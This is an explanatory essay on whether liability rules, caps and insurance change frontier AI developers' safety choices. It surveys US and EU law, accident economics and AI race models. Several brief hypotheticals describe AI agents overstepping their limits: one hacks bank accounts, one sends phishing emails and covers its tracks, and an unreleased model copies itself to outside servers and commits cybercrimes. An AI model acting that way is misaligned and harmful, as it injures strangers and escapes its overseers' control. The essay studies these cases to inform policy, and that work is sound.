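# Do Frontier AI Developers' Safety Decisions Respond to Liability?

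## What is claimed, and what AI developers can be sued for today

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others. In the United States, most of it comes from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Its rules are largely made by judges and differ slightly from state to state. Tort law applies to everyone by default, including frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI). Some proposals would limit what these companies owe after a disaster. A liability cap sets a maximum payment. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above some level. The usual American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what nuclear plant operators owe after a radioactive release.

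Critics of such proposals object that a developer who expects to pay less will take less care. How much less depends on how strongly developers react to expected payments. A company's liability exposure is the chance of harm, times the chance that the harm leads to payment, times the amount paid. As an invented example, a developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and a 50% chance of having to pay for it, has an exposure of $25 million a year from that risk. A $5 billion cap cuts this to $2.5 million, but doesn't change the exposure from a $100 million accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so a sceptic could dismiss the $22.5 million reduction as too small to matter. But if the yearly chance of disaster is one in fifty, the cap reduces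 exposure by $450 million a year, which is harder to dismiss.

Liability might change developers' behaviour for everyday harms but not for rare catastrophes, so these are separate questions. Even if it does affect behaviour for catastrophes, a particular cap on liability could make no difference, for instance because the company could never have paid more than the cap.

### Who expects developers to respond, and who doubts it

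Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped design a Rhode Island bill on AI liability, expects developers' safety decisions to respond to liability. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that developers and their customers collect the benefits of AI while strangers bear part of the harm. If developers have to pay for that harm, Weil argues, they will spend on precaution up to the point where another dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. They know better than any regulator which precautions work, and nobody has to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because developers pay according to the injuries that occur. An earlier Weil essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, rejects the Price-Anderson model of capped liability for AI, arguing that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent the disaster. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns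 on AI risk, published model bills in 2026 that rest on the same premise. The summary of one, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, promises "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". Weil also quotes a 2024 letter on a California safety bill in which Anthropic, itself a developer, favoured "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", though it was arguing against prescriptive rules at the time.

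Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, doubts that the prospect of paying damages after a disaster has much effect on these decisions. The companies are racing for a market that their investors value very highly. In his 2025 figures, OpenAI was worth about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI about 800 times. Their leaders also appear to believe that whoever first builds human-level AI will decide much of humanity's future. A developer hit with a large judgment might raise more money from shareholders. Reputation does give the industry a reason for care, since one "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt every company, but each would rather let the others pay for prevention. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Dean Ball, a policy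 analyst who otherwise takes lawsuits against AI companies very seriously, is also sceptical that liability does much to prevent catastrophes. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that managers tend to put such extreme costs out of mind, so liability alone has only a weak effect on them. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) also blames low spending on safety partly on the race, but proposes more liability as the remedy.

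Neither side has much direct evidence. Weil argues by deduction from incentives, and the Institute's summary asserts the effect without naming a developer that changed course over expected damages. Trout's cash example appeals to intuition and is slightly off-target, because a company that must hold $20 billion still owns it. A closer test of the deterrence premise (the claim that larger expected payments bring more precaution) would be to consider what Altman would do if he expected to lose the money. The strength of the race doesn't settle much by itself either, since a company can care about winning above everything and still test for another month when mistakes become more expensive.

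The positions are also closer than they sound. Weil grants that liability will not fix race dynamics, or the tendency to underfund safety research whose benefits competitors share. Trout favours strict but capped liability for a narrow class of catastrophes, because he expects insurers to discipline developers. (He works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Weil and Trout now disagree mostly about how strongly developers respond to very large, very unlikely payments.

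### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, the default rule, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts look at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and what the rest of the industry does, and they tend to ask narrow questions. In Weil's example of an SUV hitting a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be that heavy. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the model at all. A developer who met the customary standard would then owe nothing, however much damage followed, and a cap on liability would matter only to developers who fell short of that standard.

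Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting or keeping wild animals. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they warn that courts rarely add activities to this category, and typically decline to apply strict liability to makers of dangerous objects once those objects have left their possession.

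Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The defect can be an error in manufacturing, a bad design or a missing warning. For design defects, this regime has moved much closer to negligence, though people often call it strict. Since 1998, judges following the Third Restatement of Torts, a guide that many courts use, have weighed a design's risks against its usefulness, as Hyperdimensional explains. That matters for AI because complaints about a model, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, will nearly always concern its design or warnings rather than a manufacturing error.

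### Exposure under American state law

Negligence law already applies to frontier developers in every state. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe three cases in which a developer would plausibly be liable. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user asks a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built alone.

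Suits over criminal misuse of a model have the weakest legal basis. Courts often hold that a third party's misconduct breaks the chain of responsibility if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A developer that has publicly warned that people may misuse its models will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the misuse. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over plainly foreseeable misuse, and states could reach different conclusions about AI.

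Product liability is less certain still. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts mostly did not count software as a product unless it came inside a physical one, and that there was little if any case law on general-purpose AI. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a wrongful death case against Character.AI and Google, whose claims included product liability, over a 14-year-old who killed himself after an intense attachment to a chatbot (Kevin Frazier, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, AI Frontiers, 2025). The ruling let the case go forward without deciding who was right. Seven families sued frontier developers that November, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) still described those suits as among the earliest tests of such claims. The other model bill from 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare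 frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. Its stated reason is that existing law has given "inconsistent results" for software and AI. In late 2026 an American plaintiff's surest route is probably still negligence, though some courts allow product liability claims, and proving causation is an obstacle to both.

### Exposure under the EU's revised directive

Europe has settled more of this by statute. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, including as a cloud service, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software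 Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. It also exempts mere information, so a developer might try to argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is information rather than a defect in the software.

The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that courts can order the company to hand over evidence and, where proof is excessively difficult, may require the claimant to show only that a defect, or its role in the harm, was likely. Recoverable damage includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property loss and the loss of non-professional data. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes*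 (2026) notes that the directive removes the financial caps of the old regime.

Only natural persons can claim under the new directive, so a company or city government whose systems an AI agent wrecked would have to sue under some other law. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to a Jones Day commentary on Mondaq, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Frontier developers replace and update their models constantly, so the old rules should soon cover few of their products. National lawmaking has lagged. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its statute, and on 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Each country's own law still governs suits that depend on fault, because the European Commission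 withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Britain's Law Commission began consulting in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, but the law there has not changed yet.

### What a company can do about it

A developer that worries about lawsuits has several options, and taking more care is only one of them.

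- It can take more precaution, meaning more testing, stronger safeguards, tighter security or a later release.
- It can do less of the risky activity, by training or releasing fewer powerful models or by staying out of some uses and countries. Trout compares activity with miles driven, and care with how cautiously one drives each mile. Negligence suits seldom touch the mileage. Strict liability does, because the company pays for whatever harm remains after reasonable care.
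- It can disclose less. After some cyberattacks, writes Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company itself, so as not to create evidence of negligence. The legal risk may have gone down, and the company learned less about how the attackers got in.
- It can shift the cost by contract. Software companies have long sold their products "as is" and disclaimed liability in the terms of service. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the underlying model, and both its bills would void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses.
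- It can lobby for a statute that limits its liability, or trades it for something else. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one such trade, in which developers who opt into private certification gain protection from suits over their customers' misuse.

Of the items on that list, only precaution and lower activity directly reduce harm. A company that responds to a lawsuit by changing its terms of service and telling employees not to write things down has responded to liability, but its response doesn't support the deterrence premise.

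### Customers and strangers, small harms and catastrophes

Liability matters more for strangers than for customers, because strangers have little other protection. Customers can leave, demand a refund or refuse to buy, and their contract with the developer can divide the risk in advance. Trout expects competition to bring plenty of investment in fixing nuisances such as chatbots that invent company policies, because whoever fixes them will win business. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks. The victims never chose the product and cannot boycott it. Under ordinary negligence law they would have to name a specific precaution that the developer skipped and that would have saved them, and there may be none. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would let them recover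 from the developer if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and neither the user nor any intermediary intended it or could have foreseen it.

Small harms that happen often produce complaints, data and competitive pressure. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of these harms, at least until insurers write more AI exclusions, so insurers already bear some of the cost. But they cannot easily reward careful clients. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers cannot see which models a client runs or whether its controls exist. Existing policies almost always exclude the catastrophic risks of war-like acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failure, and a developer gains no dependable edge over rivals by preventing a catastrophe that may never happen.

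The line between the two kinds of harm can be odd. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in a single event or over any twelve months. Under that definition, a hundred separate suicides in a year could count as a catastrophe if a chatbot contributed to them.

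Weil concedes that ordinary damages cannot deter harms too large for anyone to pay, so he proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. He estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every such catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, they probably fall short. A liability cap that also applied to punitive damages would weaken this scheme, even if no developer could pay more than the limit.

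## The economic model: how liability, caps and limited assets change precaution

The deterrence premise comes from an economic model of accidents that Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School did much to develop. A company chooses how much to spend on precaution, x. The more it spends, the lower the chance of an accident, p(x), although each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before. If an accident does harm H and the company must pay for all of it, its expected cost is

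x + p(x)·H

A company that cares only about money picks the x that minimizes this sum. It spends on precaution until another dollar would reduce expected damages by only a dollar, and Weil thinks a liable AI developer would stop there.

In the economic model, full liability gives the best result for society. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a fully liable company counts its victims' losses as its own costs, so it takes the right amount of care. It also takes on a risky activity only if the gain exceeds the cost of precaution plus the expected harm that remains. This result assumes that the company knows how much each precaution reduces the risk and always pays for the harm it does.

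If liability is capped at an amount C that is lower than H, the company minimises x + p(x)·C instead of x + p(x)·H. Each accident costs it less, so it spends less on precaution. Limited assets have the same effect. A company whose assets A are worth less than H can't lose more than A, so it minimises x + p(x)·A. An accident therefore costs the company the smallest of H, C and A in damages.

How much sooner it stops depends on which precautions are available. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does harm of 100, and a precaution that costs 2.49 lowers its probability from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 saves 2.5 in expected damages by taking the precaution, which is just enough to justify it. Someone with assets of 20 saves only 1 and doesn't take it. So reducing the amount at stake from 100 to 50 changes nothing, but reducing it to 20 eliminates the precaution. This happens because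 the example has only one precaution. If people could adjust their spending smoothly, any reduction in the amount at stake would make them spend a bit less.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages it might owe, and so has no reason to care about the part it could never pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is thinking of building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars of losses. Since the utility can't lose more than $100 million, it may build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on running it safely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, treat insolvency, corporate limited liability and statutory caps as one problem, because all of them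 put a ceiling on what the injurer pays. In the standard model, the lower the ceiling, the less care the injurer takes. (Field studies of environmental accidents have found strong evidence of this effect, according to Trout.)

Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that an AI developer's ability to pay already works as a cap on its liability, because no single developer could pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the coronavirus pandemic. Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

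A statutory cap further weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions only if it is lower than what the company could pay. Suppose a developer could raise $100 billion after a disaster that caused $16 trillion in harm. It would already have no financial reason to care about more than 99% of the harm. A $1 billion cap would reduce what it has to lose by another 99%, to $1 billion.

The amount a frontier developer could pay in damages is hard to estimate because much of its value lies in profits it hasn't earned yet. Shavell notes that if victims could collect the gains from a risky activity, the injurer has more to lose and generally takes more care. A developer with little cash but a very valuable business therefore has more to lose than a small trucking firm with the same bank balance, because a large judgment could cost the developer's owners the whole business.

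Compulsory insurance can give a company reason to prevent harm that its own assets couldn't cover. Shavell describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Because he can't lose more than he owns, his expected damages are only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of coverage, he pays a $5,000 premium. If the insurer can see how careful he is, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected damages without insurance. So a cap combined with compulsory insurance, which is roughly what Trout wants for AI, could make a company with few assets more careful than unlimited liability alone would.

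But if the insurer can't see how careful a policyholder is, insurance makes the policyholder less careful, either because the insurer now pays part of the damages or because paying the premium leaves the policyholder with less to lose. CSIS found that insurers can't tell which models a client runs, which suggests that AI insurance may have this problem for now.

### Spending money that victims would have taken

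*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a company at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care, an exception to the rule that companies with limited assets take too little. Shavell's model assumes that precaution doesn't use up the money that victims could later collect. That fits a driver who pays attention to the road, but not a manufacturer that buys safety equipment. If precaution costs money, a company with assets A that spends x on it has only A − x left when an accident happens. It therefore minimises x + p(x)·(A − x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident.

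This makes precaution cheaper for the company, because if an accident bankrupts it, any dollar it hadn't spent on safety would have gone to its victims. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives the size of the discount. If p(x) is the probability of an accident when the company spends x on safety, an extra dollar of safety effectively costs it 1 − p(x) dollars. If the chance of an accident is 30%, that dollar costs the company 70 cents.

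A company overspends on precaution only if the discount outweighs the fact that it has less at stake than its victims do. Their equations imply that this happens only when the money the company has left after paying for precaution is less than the harm, H, but more than (1 − p)·H, where p is the chance of the harm. For a $50 billion harm, that range is $35 billion to $50 billion at a 30% chance, $49.5 billion to $50 billion at a 1% chance, and $49.95 billion to $50 billion at a 0.1% chance. Almost no company would fall in that last range, and one that did would overspend very little. Shavell also notes that the effect weakens as accidents become rarer, and Trout concludes that it wouldn't help with catastrophic tail risks.

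A rich company with a statutory cap doesn't get the discount. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, distinguish companies that pay for care and damages out of one pocket from companies that behave as if they had two. A company with $100 billion and a $1 billion cap is in the second group. It owes $1 billion after a disaster however much it spent on safety beforehand, so its safety spending doesn't reduce what victims receive. Beard's result is a good reason to doubt that bankruptcy risk always makes companies careless, but it doesn't justify caps.

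### Precautions that limit the damage

Shavell's and Beard's models both concern precautions that make an accident less likely, but other precautions reduce the harm it causes. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of lifeboats, which save lives in a shipwreck but don't prevent one. An AI developer's equivalents might be a fast way to shut down an agent that has gone wrong, or a plan for warning people whose systems it has broken into.

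A cap on damages can eliminate this kind of precaution completely. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and a shutdown system costing $60 million a year would reduce that harm to $10 billion. The system prevents $400 million of expected harm a year, so it is clearly worth having. But if the developer's liability is capped at $1 billion, it pays $1 billion if the harm occurs, with or without the system, so (leaving lost business aside) buying the system saves it nothing.

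A higher cap can leave the developer's decision unchanged. With the system, the developer's expected cost is $60 million plus 1% of $10 billion, or $160 million. Without it, the expected cost is 1% of the cap. So the developer buys the system if the cap is above $16 billion and doesn't if it is below. With a $20 billion cap, the developer still buys the system, even though the cap is far less than the $50 billion it might otherwise owe.

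Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prove the general version, in which the injurer takes either the ideal amount of damage-limiting precaution or none. If one precaution reduces both the chance and the size of the harm, a low enough cap reduces that precaution but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If the developer can buy prevention and damage limitation separately, it may give up on limiting the damage and spend more than the ideal amount on prevention. With a $15 billion cap, for example, the developer would skip the shutdown system. Each accident would then cost it $15 billion instead of $10 billion, so it would have more reason to prevent accidents.

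### What the market does without liability

Companies can lose money from an accident even if nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that firms would often make their products safer without liability, because their sales may fall if the products hurt people and because many products have to meet safety regulations anyway. They add that, on average, getting a dollar to a victim through the courts takes more than a dollar in legal expenses. According to a 2009 summary of the argument, research had not found that product liability improved safety significantly. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products, although it may be desirable where markets and regulation are weak. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) published a response, and the question remains open even for ordinary consumer goods.

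If customers know that a product is dangerous, they'll pay less for it, so the manufacturer bears the cost of the danger before anyone is hurt. Shavell thinks that compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements tend to be undesirable for this kind of harm, but he says that customers' decisions are only as good as their information about the risk. In the economic studies that Trout reviews, care tends to fall further below the ideal level when customers can see less of a product's safety, and reputation works less well as competition increases. Customers can notice that a chatbot invents citations, but it is much harder for them to notice that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, because the model will almost certainly behave normally for as long as they use it.

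None of this helps strangers such as the victims in Weil's phishing example, because their injuries don't affect what the product is worth to buyers. Trout gives an AI example for each case. In one, a company uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug that shuts down a widely used technology platform. The company can change suppliers, and other customers will hear about the bug. In the other, an unreleased model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Customers may still want the model if it would have been an excellent product.

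In practice, a developer that harmed strangers could still lose customers, who might take the accident as evidence about its other products or not want to be associated with the company. Regulators might also shut it down for a while. But there's no reason to expect these losses to match the harm. The developer might lose $30 billion of business over a $1 billion accident that got a lot of publicity, and much less over a $50 billion accident that was hard to trace to it.

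### One precaution, with and without a cap

An example with invented numbers shows how lost business interacts with a cap. A developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $50 billion of harm to strangers and costs the developer $30 billion in lost business. A precaution, such as an extra round of testing before each release, would reduce that chance to 0.5%. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, an accident costs it $80 billion, so the precaution is worth $400 million a year. With a $1 billion cap on liability, an accident costs it $31 billion, and the precaution is worth $155 million a year.

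The cap therefore changes the decision only if the testing costs between $155 million and $400 million a year. At $50 million, the developer tests with or without the cap to protect its own business, and at $1 billion it skips the testing either way.

The precaution saves strangers $250 million a year on average. If it costs $200 million, that benefit alone justifies it, but the cap makes the developer skip it. If it costs $300 million, a fully liable developer still takes it, partly to keep its customers. Whether society gains from that depends on whether the business the developer would otherwise lose would disappear or move to a rival.

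In this example, the cap lowers the value of the precaution by $245 million whether the developer would lose $30 billion of business or none. The prospect of losing business moves the range of precautions the cap affects towards more expensive ones, because the developer would take the cheap ones anyway. That range narrows if the developer would run out of things to lose, as in the last two rows of this table.

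| Developer | Value of precaution without a cap | Value with a $1bn cap | Precaution costs at which the cap changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay everything, loses no business | $250m | $5m | $5m to $250m |
| Can pay everything, loses $30bn of business | $400m | $155m | $155m to $400m |
| Worth $40bn in total, loses $30bn of business | $200m | $155m | $155m to $200m |
| Worth $30bn in total, loses all of it | $150m | $150m | None |

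So a cap on the same accident can matter greatly, a little or not at all, depending on its size, what else the developer would lose and what the precaution costs. With a $20 billion cap, a developer that can pay all damages and would lose $30 billion of business values the precaution at $250 million, and the cap changes its decision only if the precaution costs between $250 million and $400 million.

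When developers can also choose how much to spend, there is no safe range. Suppose that spending $400 million a year on safety brings the chance of the accident down to 0.5%, and that doubling the spending always halves the chance. A developer with $80 billion to lose would spend that $400 million. With the $1 billion cap, it would have $31 billion to lose, so it would spend about $250 million, and the chance would rise to 0.8%. The cap would have a much larger effect on a developer that wouldn't lose any business, cutting its spending from about $316 million to $45 million and raising the chance from 0.6% to 4.5%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption about doubling, and nobody knows how quickly the risk from frontier AI falls with spending.

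All of this assumes strict liability. Under negligence, which is what American developers mostly face, the value of the extra testing depends on whether a court would treat it as part of reasonable care. If it would, the testing removes the developer's liability entirely instead of halving the chance of it, and is worth $650 million without a cap ($500 million in avoided damages and $150 million in protected business) and $160 million with one. This is why Shavell found that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability. An injurer that meets the standard avoids all liability, so it may do so even if it could pay for only part of the harm. But if no court would require the testing, and the developer otherwise takes reasonable care, the testing protects only its business and is worth $150 million with or without a cap.

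The example also assumes that victims always win. If they proved their case only half the time under strict liability, the testing would be worth $275 million to the developer without a cap and about $152 million with one, so the cap would change fewer decisions. Besides salaries and computers, the cost of testing includes losses from delay. If a month's delay lets a rival release first, and the developer expects to lose more than $400 million as a result, it will skip the testing even if it is liable for all the harm.

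## Models of the race between AI developers

Safety work usually takes time, and a developer in a race can lose more from a delay than from a lawsuit. Several economists have built formal models of this pressure. Nearly all of these models omit liability, so they show how strong the motive to hurry might be but not how damages would change it.

Many later papers start from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each developer has a level of capability, which is how quickly it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each then chooses how much safety to add, which slows it down, and the developer that is fastest after this slowdown wins. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much developers mind losing. If the winner skimped on safety,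 there may be a disaster, in which case everyone gets 0.

Suppose a developer expects a rival to win. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.9, the developer would lose nearly everything in a disaster and gain very little by overtaking the rival, so it has good reason to be careful. If losing is worth nothing, a disaster can't make it any worse off, so it can only gain by cutting safety to get ahead. Its rivals reason the same way, so each cut in safety encourages another.

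Like that model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a disaster hurts every developer equally. Each player compares going first with letting the other go first. If the disaster would hurt it just as much either way, the disaster cancels out of the comparison, and the players race however large it is. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes a risk that doesn't cancel out, because developers who skip safety steps move faster but each risks a setback of its own. The more often a developer skips them, the likelier its setback.

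Liability is also a personal risk, as long as a court can tell whose system did the harm, because only that developer pays. So the prospect of damages could in principle slow down a developer that ignores the risk of a much larger disaster because everyone would share the harm.

### Gan's three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan builds a numerical model of three labs racing through a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A slower lab spends more months with dangerous systems, but it also learns more about safety before the strongest ones arrive. With Gan's numbers,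 the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the risk of the longer exposure.

In the model, three labs hurry because one of them will win a commercial prize, which makes up half of everything they have at stake. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three were level. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. When they move at the same speed, each lab contributes a third of the risk of catastrophe.

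Now consider whether one lab should take an extra month.

1. It gets its payoff a month later, which costs it 0.25% at Gan's discount rate.
2. Its chance of winning the prize falls, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected payoff. The total cost is 2.75%.
3. In return, the danger from its own models falls, but the danger from the other two labs doesn't. The lab gets only a third of the safety it would get if all three slowed down.
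4. So it accepts the month only if the same delay by every lab would cut the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Cumulative hazard adds up the risk from each month. A total of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and 1.39 means 75%.)

If a common rule slowed all three labs together, no lab's odds of winning would change, and the danger from all three would fall. The labs would then want the extra month even if it cut the danger by only 0.25%, one thirty-third of the cut a lab would require to slow down alone.

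In the paper's main result, racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits, capability research almost stops, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

These outcomes differ for two reasons. Labs compete for the prize, and each lab ignores the losses its own speed imposes on its rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality. How much of the difference each accounts for depends on which one Gan removes first, because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to the prize. Removing only the competition lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing only the externality lowers it to 33%.

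| | Assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | Assumed 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap explained by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share explained by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

None of these inputs was measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% is a forecast of AI takeover by 2100 that Gan uses as a cautious lower case. Gan inferred the strength of competition between labs by assuming that they put half of their computing power into research, then calculating how much competition would lead them to do so. The method breaks down if the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because impatience and the externality alone would make the labs race faster than the assumed research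 share implies. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the researchers weren't asked to assume a takeoff at full speed.

If catastrophe is very likely, the race between labs probably explains much of their risk-taking. At lower risks, more of it could come from labs ignoring the harm they do to each other, which liability might address.

### Adding liability to Gan's model

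Gan's model leaves out liability and the losses of people outside the labs. (It also leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society.) Making labs pay for outsiders' losses would at first seem to change nothing in the model, because a catastrophe already takes everything the lab owns and leaves no money for victims. The developer in the last row of the earlier table, for which a cap made no difference, is in the same position.

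Liability can matter if the lab has something the catastrophe doesn't destroy. The lab might belong to a large company with other businesses, or the law might have required it to buy insurance. The accident might also be bad enough to bring lawsuits without ending the industry.

For a lab that can pay, liability raises the cost of creating danger without changing how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning. Gan's calculation without the hazard externality shows roughly what would happen if a lab that caused a catastrophe had to compensate the other two for their losses. Competitive pressure is unchanged, but labs cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 33%. Under the lower risk assumption, it drops from 25% to about 8%.

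The same arithmetic extends to outsiders' losses, although Gan doesn't do this calculation. The hazard reduction a lab demands for a month's delay is inversely proportional to what it would lose by causing a catastrophe. Suppose a lab's own stake is $100 billion and its parent company has another $300 billion that victims could collect. Causing a catastrophe would cost the two of them four times the lab's stake, so the lab would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of about 2.1% instead of 8.3%. Capping liability at $1 billion would raise that figure back to 8.2%. The cap would remove almost all of liability's effect on this lab's decision, but would change little for an independent lab that would lose everything anyway.

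Slowing a lab to the common rule's pace would take damages of about 32 times its stake, which no company could pay. Liability could slow these labs a lot and still leave them moving much faster than they would collectively like.

Liability might also lead labs to spend more on safety without slowing down. Gan models a similar change by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs offset some of this gain by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer work makes speed less dangerous.

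### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

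If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, and the firms settle into what the paper calls pacing: a firm that gets far enough ahead pauses, and firms that are level let safety keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A firm can hold back in this model because it can see whether its rival is also holding back, and can start racing again if it isn't. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the main effect of holding back is that the firm comes second.

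Fudenberg and Koh don't model liability, but they remark that if firms bore any of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain and fewer conditions would lead both firms to race forever. A cap on liability would matter most for firms close to the point where racing stops being worthwhile. In the middle range it might have no effect, because whether two firms race could depend on how much they trust each other rather than on how much liability they face.

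They also find that pacing is harder if firms can hide their progress until they release it, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. If fear of lawsuits makes developers disclose less, liability will therefore make it harder for them to trust each other's restraint.

Competition looks worse in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and they shift towards speed when the same resources are split among more firms. Above a critical market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect a loss if they succeed. It isn't obvious that damages would stop a firm that already races despite expecting a loss. The policies the paper discusses mostly change the race itself, for example through mergers, limits on resources, or ways for firms to commit to caution.

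### Does the race outweigh the ability to pay?

Trout used to think the main problem with frontier developers was that they couldn't pay for a disaster. He changed his mind after comparing their finances with a $20 billion judgment, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it in 2025, when each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic and smaller startups might well have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI's fate would have depended on whether its investors put in more money or pulled out.

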